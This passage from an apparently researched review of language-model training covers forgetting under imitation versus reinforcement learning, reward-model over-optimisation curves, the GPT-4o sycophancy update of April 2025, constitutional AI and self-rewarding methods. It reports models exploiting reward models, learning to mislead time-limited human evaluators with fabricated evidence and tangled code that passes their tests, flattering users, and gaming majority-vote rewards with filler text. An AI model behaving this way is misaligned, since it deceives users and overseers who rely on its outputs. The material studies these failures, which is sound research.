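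The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also confounds the comparison between algorithms because it was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. This could explain part of DPO's larger effect, and why SimPO moved stances less than DPO despite having no reference policy to constrain it. The researchers instead suggest that SimPO's margin limited its effect, since the training signal weakens once the chosen response is far enough ahead. They varied the margin and found little change, but separating the two explanations would require a test at equal learning rates.

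### How far imitation and reinforcement learning move a model

A model takes much more than its stances from human text, including its knowledge, language and general skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how much of its earlier ability a model keeps when it learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some copies learned by imitation and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of copies with different settings so they could compare models that did equally well on the new task.

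The language models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier performance on unrelated benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming. The models trained by imitation got worse on these benchmarks as they improved at the new task, most sharply in mathematics.

Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the base policy to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. For the language models, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, where training could run to completion, it accounted for 96%. Measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for 58% at most.

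The image experiment also shows why the two methods differ. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd, so many different policies are perfect. The imitation labels followed one arbitrary choice among these policies, while reinforcement learning could settle on answers the network already tended to give. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the perfect labelling closest to the network's existing tendencies. Training the network to imitate those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

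Imitation therefore need not cause more forgetting. The amount depends on how far its examples are from what the model would have written anyway. In another test, imitating answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested whether penalising wrong answers helps reinforcement learning. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers did about as well as one that also penalised its mistakes, while a method that used correct and incorrect answers from outside the model behaved like ordinary imitation.

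In the pencil problem, any policy that is always correct must have a KL divergence of at least 1.14 from the reference policy, measured in the same direction as the KL penalty. Always writing the plain English solution gives 1.20, while imitating demonstrators who always mixed English and Chinese would give 3.91. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the minimum under idealised conditions. The calculation by Sinha and colleagues instead ends at the plain English solution, which is only slightly further from the reference policy.

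Training a model to copy human demonstrations moves it towards the particular people who wrote them, which can take it away from the much broader range of human text that shaped the base model. Training with an automatic checker may preserve more of that earlier influence. However, the benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct, so a model could keep its scores while its wording or values changed.

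The order of the stages matters too. In the card-game experiments, Jin and colleagues followed imitation training with reinforcement learning. One model's success rate under the altered rules rose back to 15.4%, regaining about three quarters of what it had lost during imitation. The other model's rate recovered almost completely, from 17.1% to 19.7%. Recovery was only partial when imitation had continued for too long. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restored abilities that imitation had suppressed.

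Changing the training can also remove other behaviour that human judgement probably shaped, such as leaving a question unanswered. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared how often related models did this on factual questions. A Qwen chat model with 14 billion parameters left 1,136 unanswered. A version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 left 102, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. Accuracy on the questions that all of them attempted fell slightly, from 12.5% for the chat model to 10.5% and 10.0% respectively. Imitating R1 was enough to remove most of the abstentions, so the loss does not require a program to supply the reward. However, these were existing models, so their training differed in more than the objective.

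### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If reinforcement learning stays close to the base model, it may only make the model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a high k shows roughly how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

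Models trained with verifiable rewards solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

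A model can reach the right answer to a math problem by luck, so the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to generate the trained model's solutions, and found that these resembled the more likely part of the base model's own solutions. This comparison is the most direct evidence that training selected from existing ways of reasoning, but it covers only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model to each problem.

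Adding a small KL penalty produced a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128. This is surprising if the penalty is meant to preserve variety, and it suggests that the penalty alone may not keep a wide range of human-derived solutions.

Later tests found much the same pattern in ordinary training with verifiable rewards. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters this way, and average pass@256 fell by 0.5 points. They point out that when every sampled attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. So before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they had the models imitate a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the models' ability. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base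 models. The method also changed which problems the models practised on, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model raised pass@k at every k they tested.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates its evidence for concentration by calling it "decisive". Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points on 30 problems, and the base model solved more of them than the trained model at 64 attempts. With 30 problems, a single problem accounts for 3.3 points of pass@64. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internals and reaches a related conclusion, that training changed the final distribution over outputs but did not reshape the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

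Other researchers argue that verifiable rewards can add abilities. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a method that trains for much longer with a KL penalty and periodic resets. Its developers report that the trained model found solutions that repeated sampling from the base model did not, with the largest gains where the base model had struggled. Tu and colleagues also note that verifiable rewards often look more beneficial when the score requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. But they found that several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared when the base and trained models had the same number of attempts and the test problems had not leaked into the training data.

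*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple subtasks lets a model build complex reasoning paths that the base model lacked. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features (patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text) that appear only after training. These may be new mechanisms, but they respond to ordinary mathematical English, one to "we can write" before a new equation and another to the phrase that introduces a final answer.

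The disagreement may partly reflect the choice of problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, suggests that training improves selection among possible outputs on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the edge of its ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work in which reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already covers the desired outputs well.

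Under either view, much of what the model writes still comes from human text. If training only concentrates existing abilities, pretraining supplied the solutions and the checker selected among them. If training combines familiar steps in new ways, the steps still come from pretraining, even if the whole solution is new. Among these studies, ProRL's results most strongly challenge this conclusion, although a solution that sampling failed to find may still be written in language the model learned from human text.

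But an inherited solution may not be typical of human writing, since training can make a rare style common. Pass@k measures only whether answers are correct, so it cannot show whether a model has kept its usual human style or adopted a rare one.

### Small models, short runs and automated labels

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, though Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between KL divergence and forgetting has not been tested in the largest models. A more capable model might already be able to produce more of the solutions that training rewards, or it might find unfamiliar ones more easily. The existing results do not show which effect would be larger.

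The runs were also short. *What Broke & Why* tested a model after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues examined had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result. This gap is serious because the ProRL findings come from long training in which the developers repeatedly reset the reference policy.

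The stance results depend on GPT-4o's labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with 92% of the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched GPT-4o's on 93% of 25,000 answers, though two models can make the same mistakes. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from another's largely cancels constant errors, but not errors that depend on style. If preference training makes answers warmer and GPT-4o labels warmth as support, a change in tone will look like a change in stance. Bhatia and colleagues also limited each answer to 256 tokens, so a model that learned to write longer answers could appear more one-sided because its qualifications came after the cut-off.

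## Experiments that optimise harder against human approval

A reward model is trained on a fixed set of human judgements, but a developer can train a policy against it for as long as computing resources allow. With more training, the policy moves further towards the kind of output those judgements favour, and it also exploits the reward model's mistakes more.

In the pencil problem, suppose people value the plain, mixed-language and wrong solutions at 1, 0.2 and 0, as before. But they compared very few mixed-language solutions, and the reward model wrongly scores these at 1.2, while scoring the other two kinds correctly. The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty, calculated with the formula, as the penalty weakens.

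| Penalty strength (β) | KL divergence from reference | Average score from the reward model | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 2.81 | 1.16 | 0.37 |

At first both averages rise, because the policy learns to avoid the wrong answer. Once wrong answers are rare, the policy can raise its score only by replacing plain solutions with mixed ones, which people like less. At β = 0.05 it mixes languages 78% of the time. Human feedback still strongly influences the policy, but now leads it to produce outputs that most people would reject in a direct comparison.

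### The over-optimisation experiment of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect at OpenAI. It treats the effect as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Asking people to judge outputs at every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead.

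The gold model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy alone and scored the results with the gold model.

They used reinforcement learning, in nearly all runs without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without training the policy further. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

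Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score climbs and b how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where the slope is zero. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

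The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still fit the data. This is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and b changed smoothly with their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted preferences hardly better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

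Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes. If the proxy's score equals true quality plus independent noise, some of the optimisation selects for noise. When quality and noise follow bell curves with equal variance, true quality rises only half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy continues to reward length beyond the point where it helps. OpenAI had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

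The experiment uses the gold model to define quality, so it can test whether a proxy matches the gold model's labels but not whether those labels match what people want. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so their errors may be correlated in a way that human and model errors are not.

### Later revisions of the curves

DPO over-optimises too, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements of which response wins are the gold measure. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the fact that it rises and then falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across methods and model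 sizes, and notes that it can appear before the first pass through the training data is complete.

The effect of the KL penalty is less settled. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty acted like early stopping, slowing the policy's movement without improving the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the usual penalty with an objective that has no reference policy and rewards varied outputs instead. Training with the penalty stayed stable. Without a reference policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at KL divergences that did not cause immediate collapse in models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, so a divergence that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another in the same family.

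*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed a law for the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe cleanly. The theory treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws lies about σ × √(2 log N) above the average, and selecting it requires a KL divergence of roughly log N. A policy limited to a KL divergence of K can therefore gain at most σ × √(2K).

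The comparisons impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this theory, convey nothing about any others. Combining the limits gives

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. With p at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful KL budget from about 7.1 to 13.3 and the limit on the gain by 37%. A developer who collects 500 times as much feedback can justify less than twice the divergence.

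To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured each proxy's best gold score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than the square-root curve when the labels were noisy, so the data support slow growth much more firmly than they support the square root. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

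In the theory, the gain levels off but never falls, because its ideal reward model accounts for its uncertainty about each response. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed comes from trained reward models that give confident scores to unfamiliar outputs. The 2026 experiments selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged policy, without human labels or reinforcement learning. The law is still a hypothesis about how far a real policy can safely train.

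### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

A reward model that perfectly predicted people's choices would still reproduce the weaknesses in their judgement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could check people's verdicts.

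In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One training version used a general reward model trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. Another used a reward model trained on human evaluations of answers and arguments on this kind of task.

In the programming task, the model wrote Python code. The researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had used 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests available. Strictly speaking, this is a verifiable reward, but its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

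The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after training for 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written each one. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

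| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

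Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it compares the models on the same questions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

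In the reading task, the trained model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing fabricated evidence, including statistics. In programming, training on a signal designed to imitate human approval made the model's incorrect code harder for people to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which resembled the ones the model had learned to pass.

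Researchers dispute whether ordinary preference training would do the same. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage, so they could score whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true. The policy received only a few hundred tokens of each passage during training, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

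They then switched to a newer model, gave both the policy and the reward model full passages, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% at the end of the original run. Their own test contradicts their conclusion that the missing text entirely explains the original result. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Something else they had changed, perhaps the model itself, must also have mattered.

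*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that many developers shorten inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check long documents. This is a reasonable defence of using a poorly informed judge, but it does not justify hiding the passage from the policy, which cannot learn to answer correctly without it, even with a good judge.

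The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human evaluation for either task. The finding that people working under time limits approved more wrong answers from these trained models still stands. The evidence that standard training produces such models is weak for the reading task and moderate for programming.

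*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result using a different measure. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

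OpenAI encountered a related problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

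OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update it describes added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the changes, so it is unknown how much of the shift was due to the buttons.

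Collecting more human approval before release also failed to reveal the problem. A small group of users seemed to like the new version in a trial, and OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. Users can sincerely give a thumbs-up to one flattering reply and still object to a system that flatters everyone.

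After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to treating faults of behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good, giving more weight to expert testers, and letting volunteers try some versions early. It said it was revising its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on its 2022 instruction-following models. Lowe welcomed OpenAI's account but called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

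Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the reading experiment, accept that user feedback has caused misleading behaviour in real products. They distinguish such feedback from the judgements of paid annotators, who follow instructions and have no personal stake in the answer.

### Stale comparisons and fresh ones

Collecting more thumbs-up data would probably not have corrected a signal that favoured flattery. New comparisons are more useful against the other source of over-optimisation, a reward model that is inaccurate on outputs its labelers rarely saw.

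Comparisons become less informative as the policy moves away from the one that wrote the responses being compared. In the pencil problem, only 12 of 1,000 random pairs from the reference policy contain both a plain correct solution and a mixed-language one. People prefer the plain solution 69% of the time, but there is about a 5% chance that most of those 12 choices favour the mixed-language one, which could give the reward model the error in this section's opening table. If the labeler instead compares 1,000 pairs from the policy in the table's last row, about 340 contain both solutions, which would almost certainly be enough to reveal the mistake.

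Developers can therefore work in rounds: train the policy for a while, collect comparisons of its new outputs, update the reward model and continue. Christiano and colleagues worked this way in 2017. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the gold score ends b × d × log k higher than if a single round covered the whole distance. This assumes that each round follows the same curve from its start, so the best score from k rounds would be k times the best score from one. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds.

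*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a later simulation that also used a gold model in place of people, suggests that this happens early. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was the most robust approach, but it left less freedom to optimise.

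Other studies compare fixed datasets with "on-policy" data, which consists of comparisons between outputs from the policy currently in training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites eight earlier studies in which on-policy methods clearly outperformed fixed human feedback. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes an experiment by Tang and colleagues that helps explain the difference. Policies trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, while those trained on on-policy data wrote better responses. Making the models larger did not close the gap. A policy can evidently fit the old comparisons well and still do badly on the outputs it has since learned to write.

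Fresh data is not always better, however. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, with every combination of their own outputs and outputs from elsewhere. Llama-3 benefited more from its own outputs throughout, Zephyr did so only after a round on outside data, and Phi-2 benefited more from outside data in every setting. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs examples of what people like and only later benefits from judgements of its own attempts.

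The cost of a round depends mostly on how long each judgement takes. Christiano's contractors compared two video clips in seconds, but Wen's readers took three minutes per output and earned $1.50 to $3 for each. Gao's proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. At the rates in Wen's study, collecting that many would take 100 hours and cost $3,000 to $6,000, even if judging a pair took no longer than judging one output. Judging 2,000 programs at ten minutes each would take over 330 hours. Human labels are noisier than a gold model's, so a real round would probably need more of them, although later rounds can reuse some earlier data. Training also has to pause while people make their judgements.

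Developers usually collect preference data once and leave it fixed, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* attributes to cost and delay. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many new teams skip human data and use ready-made reward models or AI-written feedback. The balance between human and AI judgements used to train the latest models is not public.

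## Experiments in which the model supplies its own training signal

Developers can avoid the cost of human comparisons by having a model judge outputs instead. People may still write the principles the model applies, or they may only choose the problems it works on. In some self-play systems, the model also writes the problems.

### Feedback from written principles

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces human labels about harm with a model's judgements under a list of written principles, the constitution. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful. The model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticises each answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs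 of answers, and a feedback model reads each pair as a multiple-choice question, with a randomly drawn principle as the criterion. The feedback model's probabilities for "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to 1, become the preference label. If it gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, the label is 75% for A. Developers then use these labels for ordinary preference training.

People still judge helpfulness and choose the prompts. For harm, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), they mostly choose principles instead of labelling tens of thousands of pairs. If training draws one of 58 principles for each of 100,000 comparisons, rewording a single principle can therefore change about 1,700 labels. With 15 principles, it can change about 6,700. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical selection method and 300 conversations to choose 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles, then trained a model on them.

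A principle's effect also depends on how the feedback model interprets it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but nearly unbiased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. A careless labeler's mistakes partly average out, while a model that misinterprets a principle repeats the error in every comparison. The same review reports that human evaluators rated models trained on AI feedback as more harmless than models trained on human feedback, but it also cites work suggesting that many gains came from using a much stronger model as the critic, in which case the principles contributed less. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes a loss of helpfulness, and a reported collapse when researchers applied the method to a small Llama model.

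Later versions mainly change who chooses the principles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body, selected for instance to be representative, replaces the designers in choosing them. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model extracts principles from existing human annotations. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a participatory process for revising the constitution over time. It accepts that the feedback model's abilities limit the quality of the feedback, and this limit remains even when the constitution is better chosen.

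### Models that grade their own answers

A developer can also drop the principles and ask the model whether its own answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes an expression and then judges whether it is correct, and its yes or no becomes the reward. People choose the puzzles and write the grading prompt.

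The method relies on answers being easier to check than to find. Finding an expression that makes 46 from 3, 7 and 25 takes some search, but checking that 25 + 3 × 7 is 46 takes one line. Around step 200, the grades became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the grader, but they recovered and stayed right more than half the time. Although that is a modest rate for a yes-or-no judgement, the policy's true accuracy kept rising. A chat-trained version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. It learned with either of two grading prompts, whereas the base model learned with only one, so a person's choice of wording could determine whether training worked.

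He and colleagues class this reward as external to the model because arithmetic determines the correct answer. However, the model does the arithmetic itself during training, and if a model graded the tone or honesty of its own writing, no similar rules would correct its mistakes.

### Majority votes

Majority voting, which rewards solutions that end in the most common answer, needs no explicit judgement of quality. People supply only the problems and a rule for comparing final answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, then with enough samples the wrong answer wins the vote and training rewards it.

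He and colleagues apply the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, which multiplies the odds of the winning answer by exp(1/β). In the table, β is 1, and each round is assumed to reach its optimum, which becomes the reference policy for the next round.

| Round | Winner of the vote | Runner-up | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
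| 3 | 93.1% | 4.1% | 2.9% |

A training rule that uses the model's own answers as its signal lowers accuracy from 35% to about 4% when a wrong answer starts out more likely than the right one. If the right answer starts with a probability of 40% and the wrong one with 35%, the same rule raises accuracy from 40% to 93%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that in both cases the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 100%.

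Real votes are less predictable at the start. With 64 samples, the 40% answer beats the 35% answer in only about 68% of votes, and raising that to 95% would take roughly 800 samples. Early updates can therefore reinforce either answer, until one has a lead too large for sampling noise to reverse.

As He and colleagues show, the policy in the limit becomes the reference policy restricted to outputs that end in the winning answer. A vote, like an answer key, therefore doesn't change the relative odds of plain and mixed-language solutions that reach that answer. In long runs, however, models have moved further from their original style than this result implies.

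Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 17,398 competition problems, using votes among 32 of its own solutions to each problem as the training signal. Accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did under training with true answers, and peaked at roughly double the original model's accuracy after 400 to 600 steps. Accuracy then collapsed, while agreement among the answers and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

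This policy is optimal under the reward, because identical answers always agree. It is also a clear case of training without human labels producing text that nobody can interpret. The random tokens were probably filler rather than a private form of reasoning, since the answer hardly depended on the question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled problems to decide when to stop, so that training ends at the peak, which would give people's answers some influence again.

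### Confidence as a reward

Confidence rewards score a response using the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens, without comparing answers. People choose only the problems and the formula. One version multiplies the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003, so training favours very short responses. Other versions average the model's certainty over all the tokens, and a model can raise that average by repeating predictable text. He et al. observed both failures in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform. It eventually degraded in nearly all the settings they tried, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps.

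Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared votes and self-certainty as training signals for Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 training problems. Votes helped only the Qwen models that had extra mathematical pretraining, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) also found that such signals improved programming early in training but risked reinforcing wrong solutions later.

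### Why the same loop helps and then collapses

Wrong votes appear to be the main cause of collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) masked them during training, and performance stabilised. But the calculation for a single problem cannot explain why a model comes to give the same answer to every problem, or why the number of problems matters. In the experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse.

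*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the difference to parameters that many problems share. With N problems, a parameter specific to one problem receives 1/N of the training signal, while a shared parameter, such as a general leaning towards a certain number, receives the signal from all of them. When there are few problems, each answer settles before the shared leaning can grow, but when there are many, the leaning has time to overturn the individual answers.

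Ding works this out for problems with two possible answers and three samples per vote. If a problem's preferred answer has probability p, its preference grows at a rate proportional to F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which peaks at about 0.096. In simulations, collapse begins at roughly

N = 2.6 / [ λ² × log( 0.096 / F(p) ) ],

where λ measures how strongly each answer depends on the shared parameter. With p at 62% and λ at 0.1, the threshold is about 490 problems, and doubling λ lowers it to about 120. When p is above 79%, a small shared leaning dies out however many problems there are. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism there. The theory's forecasts for individual runs were poor, however: they were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

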